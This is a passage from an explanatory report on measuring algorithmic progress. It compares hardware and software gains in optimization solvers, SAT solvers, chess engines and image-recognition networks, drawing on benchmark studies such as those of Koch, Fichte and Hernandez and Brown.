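Koch and colleagues ran releases of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from about 2001 on a modern desktop computer, along with newer releases of these solvers and two more recent ones, Gurobi and COPT. For each problem, they used the time of the fastest solver in each generation, at its default settings. To deal with timeouts, they reported one result for problems that both generations could solve within the time limit and another for the rest.

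On the problems that both generations solved within 24 hours, the newer solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for MIPs. But the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems (62%) in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, and the new ones solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken on them, and Koch and colleagues reject as misleading the 830-fold speedup obtained by dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds.

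More computing power would not have helped the old solvers much. Raising their time limit from 2 hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more problems. Problems that had been unsolvable became solvable mostly because of better algorithms.

To measure the hardware gain, the researchers timed code that had not changed, a routine for network problems that took exactly the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions of CPLEX. It ran about 20 times faster on the new desktop than on an 870 MHz Pentium III, but only about 10 times faster when the desktop's other cores were busy. Multiplying the software gains by 20 gives total speedups of 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for MIPs.

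The software figure for MIPs probably includes some hardware progress. The new solvers could use eight processor cores and the old ones could use only one, so part of the factor of 50 comes from the extra cores. The new generation also had three MIP solvers to choose from on each problem, while the old generation had two.

| Study | Type | Problems averaged | Software gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
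| Bixby, 1988–2004 | Linear | Not stated | 3,300 | 66% |
| Bixby, 1991–2007, chained | MIP | Up to 1,892 | 29,000 | 90% |
| Lodi, 1991–2007, direct | MIP | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% |
| Koch and colleagues, 2001–2020 | Linear | 56 | 9 | 12% |
| Koch and colleagues, 2001–2020 | MIP | 105 | 50 | 22% |

The table suggests that progress in linear programming slowed, and Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004. The evidence of a slowdown is weaker for MIPs, because the drop from 90% to 22% a year mostly disappears if Lodi's figure replaces Bixby's.

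The choice of test problems affects all these results. According to slides by Koch and colleagues, a problem could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark only if at least one of the solvers its curators considered could solve it within four hours, and at least half of them took 10 seconds or more. The benchmark therefore leaves out problems that current solvers cannot solve, on which there may have been no progress. Five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB, for example, were still unsolved. Vendors also tune their products on MIPLIB, which favours recent releases. But a library can also understate progress. Users rarely submit models that no solver can handle yet, so it can miss whole kinds of planning that a later solver makes practical.

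Changes in hardware are making it harder to compare old and new solvers fairly by running them on the same machine. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips (GPUs), which suit dense tables of numbers better than the tables in these problems, which are mostly zeros. A 2026 survey, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, lists GPU acceleration among the newer techniques. A method designed for a GPU may be slower than an old one on an ordinary processor but much faster on a GPU, in which case no single machine gives a neutral comparison.

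### How cutting planes came into use

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. In the factory example, y ≤ 3 is a cut. If x is 1 or less, demand limits y to 3, and if x is 2 or more, capacity does. Adding this constraint rules out the plan with 1.5 machines, and the linear program then gives x = 2 and y = 3 without branching.

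Ralph Gomory found a way to generate cuts automatically from the simplex method's final equations. Let s = x + 2 − y and t = 5 − x − y be the unused amounts of demand and capacity. Both are zero at the fractional optimum and cannot be negative. Subtracting t from s and solving for x gives x = 1.5 + s/2 − t/2. Since x must be an integer, it is either at least 2, which requires s ≥ 1, or at most 1, which requires t ≥ 1. Either way s + t ≥ 1, and since s + t = 7 − 2y, this means y ≤ 3. The equations and the cut come from *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Linear Programs*.

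One cut is rarely enough for a large problem, so solvers combine cuts with branching, a method called branch and cut. The cuts lower the estimate of the best value each branch could yield, so the solver can discard more branches early. Of the 339 MIPs that Koch and colleagues tested, the solvers from about 2001 solved two without branching, and those from 2020 solved 25.

Gomory had his first cuts by late 1957. Cornuéjols (2012), in *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts*, recounts that when Gomory told a colleague, Martin Beale, that he could solve linear programs in whole numbers, Beale replied "but that's impossible". Gomory programmed the method at night on a machine with about 100 characters of memory and solved problems with four or five variables. On larger computers, some problems ran on and on. He extended the method to MIPs in 1960, but in 1963 he described the new cuts as almost completely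 untested on computers.

For another 30 years, textbooks called Gomory's cuts elegant but impractical, and researchers instead designed special cuts for particular problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. One technical objection was that a cut made in one branch may be invalid in another, because it can depend on the constraints that define the first branch. Righini's *Gomory cuts in branch-and-cut algorithms* says this was long considered a main obstacle to combining the cuts with tree search.

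In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to test Gomory's cuts on MIPLIB. Branch and bound alone solved 55% of the problems, and adding the cuts raised this to 86%. Ceria added many cuts at once, rather than one at a time as Gomory had, and combined them with branching. The team also found a simple adjustment that made a cut from one branch valid in the others. One referee objected that their paper contained nothing new, and another distrusted the results enough to ask for the code. *Gomory cuts revisited* appeared in 1996, after the journal's editor overruled a recommendation to reject it.

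Vendors of commercial solvers had ignored other evidence too. In 1983 and 1987, researchers modified two commercial programs to show that cuts could solve real problems that had seemed intractable, but the vendors left their basic MIP methods unchanged. Bixby thinks the solvers of the 1970s held the field back because they were good enough. For version 6.5, CPLEX's developers set out to include as many of the neglected ideas as possible. Bixby dates that release to 1998, and Cornuéjols dates the arrival of Gomory's cuts in commercial solvers to 1999. The 1960 cuts therefore took almost 40 years to be adopted, but only about six of those years came after Ceria's experiments.

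Later tests confirmed how much the cuts contributed. Cornuéjols reports an experiment in which Bixby and four colleagues switched off features of the 2002 version of CPLEX one at a time and ran it on 106 problems. Without any cuts the solver was 54 times slower, and without presolve, which simplifies a problem before the search begins, it was 11 times slower. Bixby and Rothberg (2007), in *Progress in computational mixed integer programming*, also found that disabling presolve slowed solving by a factor of about ten. Of the eight types of cut in CPLEX, Gomory's mattered most, but removing them alone slowed the solver by a factor of only 2.5. The eight individual factors multiply to about 10 rather than 54 because the remaining cuts partly make up for any type that is removed.

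Better linear programming solvers made branch and cut practical to adopt. Branch and cut solves a linear program at every branch and again after each round of cuts, so the faster dual simplex method of 1994 sped up the whole search. Numerical stability also mattered, because a rounding error can produce a cut that removes the true optimum. Cornuéjols lists more stable solvers among his reasons for the approach's success, although practitioners still occasionally lose the optimal solution this way.

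Researchers also gained easier access to good software. The leading solvers of the 1970s were closed systems that were hard to use in experiments that kept adding constraints. CPLEX came as a library that other programs could call, and Bixby credits this design with helping people develop new integer-programming methods. MIPLIB then gave researchers a common set of problems, so sceptics could check results like Ceria's.

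Commercial rivalry is harder to assess. CPLEX had competitors in the 1990s, including Xpress and IBM's OSL, but Bixby attributes version 6.5 to the backlog of unused research and doesn't mention competitive pressure. The evidence of rivalry is better for later years, when Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University published regular comparisons of solvers. Koch and colleagues describe the benchmarking as fierce, particularly until 2018, with considerable tuning on the MIPLIB problems.

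## SAT solvers and chess engines: improvement through contests and automatic tests

Programs that solve logic problems and programs that play chess have competed in public for decades, so both fields have long performance records. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used these records in an early comparison of algorithmic progress across fields. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI, published the report to help predict how fast AI might improve itself. The institute's announcement defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. The six domains were logic solvers, chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, integer programming, and some machine learning.

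Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, but the evidence is uneven. Where nobody had run old and new programs on the same machine, Grace subtracted an approximate hardware contribution from the total improvement. The physics figures came from the report in which the Department of Energy argued for spending on simulation, and the integer programming figures included Bixby's speedups and Grötschel's result on a single planning problem. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing used for each record also grew about 10,000-fold, which hides the contribution of better algorithms.

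Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast. Contests are better evidence, because the organizers plan the measurement before anyone knows the results.

### How SAT solvers work

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, and at least one part of each clause must hold. For example:

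- Clause 1: not A, or B
- Clause 2: not A, or C
- Clause 3: not B, or not C, or D
- Clause 4: not C, or not D

Setting all four variables to false satisfies every clause. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and the formulas can have tens of thousands of variables. No known method is fast on every formula, so researchers compare solvers by running them on collections of problems.

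The standard method of the early 1990s, DPLL, guesses the value of one variable, works out which other values the guess forces, and backs up when a clause fails. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which began with the solver GRASP in 1996, also records the reason for each failure. Suppose the four clauses belong to a larger formula with another variable, E:

1. The solver guesses that E is true. This forces nothing in these clauses.
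2. It guesses that A is true. Clauses 1 and 2 then force B and C to be true, and clause 3 forces D to be true.
3. Clause 4 now fails, because C and D are both true.
4. The solver traces the forced values back and finds that A alone caused the failure. It adds a new clause, "not A".
5. It jumps back past the guess about E, which played no part, and continues with A false.

DPLL would switch A to false only temporarily, and could set it to true again after changing E. With 30 irrelevant variables in place of E, it could reach the same failure about a billion times (2^30). In practice, most learned clauses contain several variables.

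Chaff, a solver from 2001, made the method much faster. It watches only two parts of each clause and skips the clause until one of them becomes false. When guessing, it gives priority to variables that appeared in recent conflicts. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, clause learning combined with such rules for guessing solved some industrial verification problems up to 100 times faster than any other approach.

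### Old solvers on new machines

The SAT competitions of 2007 and 2009 used the same hardware and some of the same problems. Grace found that the best time on a repeated industrial or handcrafted problem fell by an average of 13% a year. This is probably an underestimate, because the average gives extra weight to problems that someone happened to solve unusually quickly in 2007. Problems that people chose afterwards to illustrate progress show much faster improvement. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, on unspecified hardware.

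*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared algorithms and hardware directly by running three old solvers on a 2019 computer and three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

The original version of the experiment did not check the solvers' answers. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call it bogus. On one problem with no solution, an old solver called zChaff answered "satisfiable" within 0.1 seconds, without having made a single guess. In a revised version from 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers and replaced two of the three old solvers. These are the revised numbers of problems solved:

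| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three from 2003, average | 41 | 91 |
| Three from 2016–2019, average | 92 | 186 |
| Three from 2003, solved by at least one | 53 | 134 |
| Three from 2016–2019, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

On average, old solvers on the new computer did almost exactly as well as new solvers on the old one. At least one of the three old solvers solved 134 problems on the new computer, and at least one of the three new solvers solved 124 on the old one. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", but a near tie doesn't support that claim. The comparison somewhat favors hardware, since the computers are 20 years apart and the solvers only 13 to 16.

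The choice of old solvers also affected the result. In the original version, the old solvers solved an average of 80 problems on the new computer, even counting wrong answers. The old solvers that replaced them averaged 91.

The table also shows that better hardware and better algorithms reinforce each other. Twenty years of hardware progress let the old solvers solve about 50 more problems and the new solvers 94 more. Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that represent different periods. Knuth's plain DPLL solver solved 6 problems on either computer, while his clause-learning solver solved 30 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

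Some new solvers also depend on new hardware. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 contest, solved only 72 problems on the old computer, while the other two solved 100 and 105. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that its developers tuned it for modern chips with large caches.

For *The SAT Museum*, Biere and colleagues collected and repaired past competition winners and ran them all on identical machines from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. Slides for a later talk, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), give detailed results, including these:

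| Solver | 2011 contest problems solved (of 300) | 2022 contest problems solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose, 2012 | 213 | 201 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 245 | 284 |

Between 2008 and 2021, SAT solvers made similar gains on older and newer problems, equal to 49% and 45% of the problems MiniSat had left unsolved. The number solved rose by only 27% on the older problems, compared with 49% on the newer ones, because MiniSat had left fewer of the older problems unsolved. The difference therefore doesn't show that newer problems favour newer solvers.

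Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all compete in or help organize the contests, and that developers tune solvers on past contest problems. Their data show a small sign of this tuning. The 2022 winner solved 290 of the 2021 problems, while the 2021 winner it was built on solved 284. On the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen, the newer solver solved 281 and the older one solved 284. This effect is tiny compared with the gains over decades.

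### How competitions spread techniques

The current series of SAT competitions began in 2002. Only 4 of the 19 solvers that year used clause learning, and many crashed. Entrants did not have to publish their code, and some kept it secret. Later rules required source code, and the success of MiniSat, a short and readable free solver, helped persuade the community to share. By 2009 the contest had a separate track for modified versions of MiniSat (*SAT 2009 Competition*, 2009).

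Entrants could then start from the best available solver and add one idea. Glucose, which grew out of MiniSat, won in 2011 and 2012 with a better rule for deciding which learned clauses to keep. MapleSAT was built on Glucose, and versions of it won every year from 2016 to 2019. Each of those four winners came from a different team and added something new. Kissat won in 2020, and other teams won with modified versions of it in the next two years.

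SAT solvers could adopt new techniques very quickly. Researchers published chronological backtracking, a new way of backing up after a conflict, in 2018, and a solver that used it won that year's contest. The 2019 winner filtered out duplicate learned clauses a year before the main paper on that technique appeared. Gomory's cuts, by comparison, took almost 40 years to reach commercial solvers. But the two SAT examples come from winning solvers, so we can learn little from them about good ideas that nobody entered.

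Competition rules also spread the use of proofs that make a solver's answers easier to check. Early solvers often gave wrong answers, and nobody could easily check a claim that a formula had no solution. Organizers later required solvers to output a proof of each such claim, which another program can verify. Writing the proof takes extra work, so this improvement appears only as a slowdown in a comparison of running times.

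### Chess ratings and the share of hardware

A chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Elo ratings measure its strength from the results of games. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

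To compare engines rather than computers, testers give both sides the same hardware and time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard machines. The association replaces those machines from time to time. In 2008 it moved to much faster computers just as a strong new engine, Rybka 3, took the lead, so the jump in its ratings reflects both the new hardware and the new engine. Grace estimated that top programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and that very roughly half of the gain came from hardware.

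In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Michael Hippke separated the effects of hardware and algorithms by rerunning old software. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, a good desktop processor became about 8 times faster. Making Stockfish 3 run 8 times faster closed 30 to 50% of the Elo gap, leaving 50 to 70% attributable to algorithms. The range reflects two estimates of the gap, 631 and 379 points. The larger one presumably comes from the Stockfish team's matches between successive versions, which Hippke says inflate the gain.

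A Stockfish developer quoted in *Software vs hardware* (2022), a discussion on a computer chess forum, estimated that software had contributed a factor of 400 since about 2010 and hardware a factor of 10. That looks far more favourable to software than Hippke's factor of 32 over 8 years, but the annual rates are not so far apart. A factor of 400 over about 11 years is 72% a year, and Hippke's figure implies 54%. Rough forum estimates that cover about 25 years give hardware the larger share, at around 70%.

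Such results depend on the period and on which engine's thinking time is adjusted. Each doubling of speed tends to add fewer Elo points as an engine gets stronger, so an old engine may need vastly more time to reach a modern rating. Slowing a modern engine until it matches the old one's rating could give a much smaller factor.

Newer engines may also owe part of their advantage to being designed for faster computers, as MapleSat19 seems to. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments on this question. Hippke's other tests show that modern engines keep much of their advantage on old machines. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke reports that Stockfish 8 drops from about 3,400 Elo to 3,000 on the equivalent of a desktop computer from 1997, the year IBM's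 supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop processor from 1994.

### Fishtest: accepting changes by statistical test

Stockfish is free software, and anyone can propose a change to it. Since 2013 its developers have tested proposals with Fishtest, a system that Gary Linscott created to run games on volunteers' computers. Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one, with equal time for both, until the change passes or fails a statistical test. A change normally has to pass in fast games and again in slower ones before the maintainers add it.

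Most successful changes gain only a few Elo points, so detecting them takes many games. A gain of 2 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%, or about 29 extra points in 10,000 games. If 60% of games end in draws, luck typically shifts the total by about 32 points, so even 10,000 games are too few to detect the gain reliably.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test. As results come in, it calculates how much more likely they would be if the change gained, say, 2 Elo than if it gained nothing. The change passes when this ratio reaches 19 to 1 and fails when it falls to 1 to 19, which keeps the chance of either kind of error to about 5%. Clear cases end early. The table compares this with a test of fixed length that has the same error rates, again with 60% draws:

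| True gain | Expected score | Games in a fixed test | Average games in a sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Elo | 51.44% | 5,200 | 2,600 |
| 2 Elo | 50.29% | 131,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 Elo | 50.14% | 523,000 | 256,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games. At 30 seconds per game, 64,000 games would take 22 days on one processor core but only about half an hour on 1,000 cores, which is why the volunteers matter. The test rejects bad changes sooner; with the same settings, a change that loses 2 Elo fails after about 24,000 games on average.

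Some useless changes still get through. A change with no effect has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing each stage and a 1 in 400 chance of passing both. Changes that pass have been luckier than average in testing, so adding up their measured gains would overstate the total improvement.

### How NNUE passed from shogi to Stockfish

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that its developers wrote and tuned, based on factors such as piece values and king safety. Neural networks could evaluate positions better, but large ones were too slow for an engine that examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor.

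In 2018 Yu Nasu published NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Because a move changes very little on the board, an engine can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. Each input represents a piece on a particular square, combined with the position of the king. In the version that Stockfish first adopted, up to 30 inputs are active at once for each player, and each adds its own list of 256 numbers to a running total. Calculating a player's total from scratch takes up to 7,680 additions. An ordinary move turns one input off and another on, so the engine can subtract one list and add another, in 512 operations. The remaining layers are small.

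Shared code made it easier to move NNUE from shogi to chess. Nasu designed the network for the shogi engine YaneuraOu, which already used search methods from Stockfish. Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer, added NNUE to a separate copy of Stockfish in 2019, and volunteers trained stronger networks for it in 2020. The main Stockfish project adopted NNUE that August, two years after Nasu published the design. The developers measured a gain of about 93 Elo in 60,000 fast games.

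Elo at fixed time per move counts all of this as algorithmic progress. Both engines get equal computing power during the game, but the measure leaves out the computing used beforehand, when Stockfish evaluated millions of positions by searching ahead and developers trained the network on them.

### What each route rewards and misses

SAT competitions rank whole solvers once a year, so a team can enter a solver with several new parts that work well only together. The ranking then doesn't show which part helped. Biere and colleagues concede that they do not know whether all the techniques in modern solvers are useful. Fishtest tests each change separately, but it would normally reject the first step of a redesign if that step made the engine weaker. NNUE's supporters avoided this problem by developing NNUE in a separate copy of the engine until that copy was much stronger than the original.

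Both routes favour whatever the test measures. SAT competitions reward solving separate problems within a time limit, but in many applications a solver must handle a long series of related problems. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, cited by Biere and colleagues, compared the winners of 2016 to 2020 with the much older MiniSat on such a task. The newer solvers were no better, except on two families of problems. Fishtest rewards beating the previous version of Stockfish, which is easier than improving by the same amount against other opponents.

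Both routes also rely on published code, as does the later nanoGPT speed contest for training small language models. It is hard to measure how much sharing code speeds up progress. Robert Houdart said his chess engine Houdini, the top-rated engine in 2013, would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from two open-source engines. Yet Grace found no clear improvement in the best ratings between 2008 and 2013. Stockfish improved greatly over the next eight years, but it had Fishtest throughout and NNUE at the end, so the effect of open code cannot be separated from theirs.

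## Image recognition: the compute needed to match AlexNet

Chess testers give two engines the same computing power and compare their strength. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown instead set a fixed accuracy in 2020 and compared the compute used to train models to reach it. Their study brought this kind of measurement into deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

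ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs from the web, which Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. The organizers of an annual contest chose 1,000 categories, and later revised the selection by adding 90 dog breeds so that programs had to detect fine details. Entrants trained their programs on 1.28 million images and then had to label new ones. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a program's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy, the contest's measure, is the share for which any of its five best guesses is right.

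Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto created AlexNet (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). It won the 2012 ImageNet competition by about 11 percentage points (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). Krizhevsky had trained it on one computer with two NVIDIA graphics cards. Very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*.

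### The 44-fold reduction

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level that their copy of AlexNet reached. They used open-source re-implementations of 15 networks, including AlexNet, and got figures for one more, EfficientNet, from its developers. They calculated training compute as

$$\text{compute} = 3 \times \text{operations per image} \times \text{images} \times \text{passes}$$

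A pass is one run through all the training images. The factor of 3 is there because adjusting the parameters takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction. For AlexNet, this gives 3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90, or about 2.7e17 FLOP. These networks set records for the lowest compute:

| Date | Network | Operations per image (billions) | Passes | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
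|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | AlexNet | 0.77 | 90 | 2.7e17 | 1 |
| September 2014 | GoogLeNet | 2.00 | 8 | 6.1e16 | 4.3 |
| April 2017 | MobileNet | 0.57 | 11 | 2.4e16 | 11 |
| July 2017 | ShuffleNet | 0.14 | 24 | 1.3e16 | 21 |
| June 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 0.14 | 20 | 1.1e16 | 25 |
| May 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.39 | 4 | 6.0e15 | 44 |

The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, which Hernandez and Brown report as a halving every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

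Records went to networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which were designed to run on mobile devices with little compute, rather than to the most accurate networks of their time. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, reached the target with less than half of AlexNet's compute, but this was far from a record. VGG-11 also ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's level. Size was part of the reason, as ResNet-50's compute fell by a further factor of 2.1 when Hernandez and Brown shrank it to suit the easier target.

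The figure of 44 depends on some details of the AlexNet run. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and the gain would have been 30 if training had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also trained every network except AlexNet with their smoother learning rate schedule, which favoured the newer networks. But their copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial parameters than the original, which would make the gain look smaller. The count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute used to find EfficientNet's design by an automated search through possible networks.

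### How the threshold changes the gain

The main objection to this method is that the answer depends on the accuracy chosen. In an invented example, an old method levels off just below 70% accuracy however much compute it gets, and a new method does not:

| Accuracy required | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 60% | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 65% | 4,000 | 8 | 500 |
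| 75% | Cannot reach it | 50 | Unbounded |

Suppose that the compute available to researchers grew from 2 units to 200 over the same period. With a threshold of 60%, the new method looks unimportant because the old one would have reached it anyway, but with a threshold of 75%, the new method is entirely responsible for reaching it.

Hernandez and Brown checked a second threshold, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and were surprised to find nearly the same halving time, 17 months. This result is uncertain because they give the reduction in compute as tenfold, but the table OpenAI published with the results lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the EfficientNet that matched it, a ratio of 23.

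Measuring from AlexNet also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. No earlier system had reached 79.1% accuracy, so nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach it, or whether they could have reached it at all. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time achievements account for more progress than the later savings, perhaps a factor of 100 or more.

### A scaling law with a time trend

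Erdil and Besiroglu's alternative, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, was to fit one equation to published results at all levels of accuracy. Leaving out random error, it predicts top-1 accuracy P as a product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\, t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln K$$

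$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}\, t + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln M$$

Here t is the number of years since 2012, K is training compute relative to AlexNet's, and M is the number of training images relative to ImageNet's 1.28 million. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The two terms with t represent better methods, which give better results each year from the same compute or the same data.

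The fitted values for C are 0.889, 0.159 and 0.154, and those for D are 1.783, 0.019 and 0.063. The variables t, ln K and ln M are all zero for AlexNet, so its predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%.

A year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better methods are therefore equivalent to doubling the compute every 0.107/0.159 years, or about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to resampled versions of the data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. The average is equivalent to multiplying the compute by about 2.5 each year, and the interval by 1.4 to 10. They could not distinguish the yearly improvement in the use of data from zero.

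Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset extends a 2020 collection by Neil Thompson and colleagues and covers more than a hundred networks, with at most three from each paper. They left out re-implementations, which might benefit from newer software, and networks found by automated search, such as EfficientNet. More than half of the networks were trained on the same images, so the data contain little information about the effect of using more. Erdil and Besiroglu added a mild assumption that each coefficient is close to zero, to keep the estimates from taking unrealistic values. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because the data were too poor to show whether it was speeding up or slowing down.

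The equation avoids the threshold problem by assuming that a year of progress multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every level of accuracy. But the compute needed for a particular accuracy still depends on D. The data term caps accuracy at 86% with the methods of 2012 and ImageNet's own training images, and near that cap a slight improvement in D greatly reduces the compute needed. This is presumably why the estimated halving time falls from 7.7 months for a threshold of 60% to 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months for 88%, with most of the tenfold variation occurring between 84% and 88%.

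Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown got a slower rate partly because they chose an easy threshold. The threshold explains little of the difference, because even at 60%, slightly below AlexNet's level, the fitted equation gives 7.7 months rather than 16. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that their own method captures better software for graphics chips. This is doubtful because they estimated most of the compute by counting operations, and faster software doesn't change the count. Their interval includes 16 months, so the two estimates may be consistent.

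### Dividing the credit

Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms is difficult because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose an old network scores 60%. More compute alone would raise this to 68%, better algorithms alone to 72%, and both together to 76%. If compute comes first, it adds 8 points and the algorithms add 8. If the algorithms come first, they add 12 and compute adds 4. Erdil and Besiroglu used the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. In this example, it credits algorithms with 10 of the 16 points and compute with 6.

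"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" attributes 65% of the predicted improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to algorithms and 35% to compute. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and later network, algorithms account for 42%, compute for 44% and data for 15%. For some pairs of later networks, the share of algorithms is as low as 25%. Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45% algorithms, 45% compute and 10% data.

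These shares come from the fitted equation, so its uncertainty applies to them too. A direct experiment gives stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that better methods help even without more compute or data. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern training techniques, which cut its error rate by more than half. But a small version of a modern Transformer did poorly with the same compute as the 1989 network. Some newer designs are improvements only at larger scales, which a single yearly rate of progress doesn't show.

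### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Years of work on one benchmark can produce methods that suit the benchmark better than they suit the task. To test for this, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test images in 2019, following ImageNet's original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that networks did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer networks, though we would expect it to be larger if researchers had gradually fitted their designs to the old test images. Six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar improvements on ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet.

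The progress was therefore real, but its size is less certain. About 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. When experts listed all the labels that fit, the relative gains between networks shrank, so some of the apparent progress probably came from better guesses about which label the annotators had picked. These tests also compare accuracies and rankings, not the compute needed to match AlexNet. On other photographs, the reduction in compute might be 10-fold or 100-fold rather than 44-fold.

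Hernandez and Brown had only a few comparisons for tasks other than image recognition. In English-to-French translation, a Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. In Go and the video game Dota 2, single research groups cut the compute for their own systems 8-fold and 5-fold, respectively, within about a year. These were all popular tasks on which researchers had made obvious progress, and Hernandez and Brown warn that gains could be much smaller on others, such as some kinds of reasoning.

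Hernandez and Brown also used the image result to estimate how much effective compute had grown in the largest AI training runs. The compute used in these runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and multiplying this by the 25-fold efficiency gain from AlexNet to ShuffleNet v2 gave a 7.5 million-fold increase. This assumes that savings on small image networks also apply to very large runs on other tasks. They call the estimate speculative, but think 25 is more likely too low than too high.

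### How the methods came into use

Most of the networks in the comparison were available as examples for PyTorch, a free software library, with recommended settings. Anyone could train one and test it on the same images without needing the original code. The Computer History Museum released the original AlexNet code only in March 2025, long after other programmers had rebuilt the network.

Libraries also began to distribute pretrained weights, the parameters of networks already trained on ImageNet. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays can download such a network, replace its last layer, and train it a little further on its own images. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet networks on other sets of images and found that they ranked almost the same as on ImageNet, so users could choose a network by its ImageNet score. Downloading weights saves nearly all of the original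 training compute, and the 44-fold figure does not include this saving.

Researchers also adopted individual techniques because of good ImageNet results. Freiesleben and Zezulka give dropout and batch normalization as examples. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network according to their average and spread over a batch of images. Its inventors reported that it let them match a network called Inception with 14 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown could not get a ShuffleNet to learn without it.

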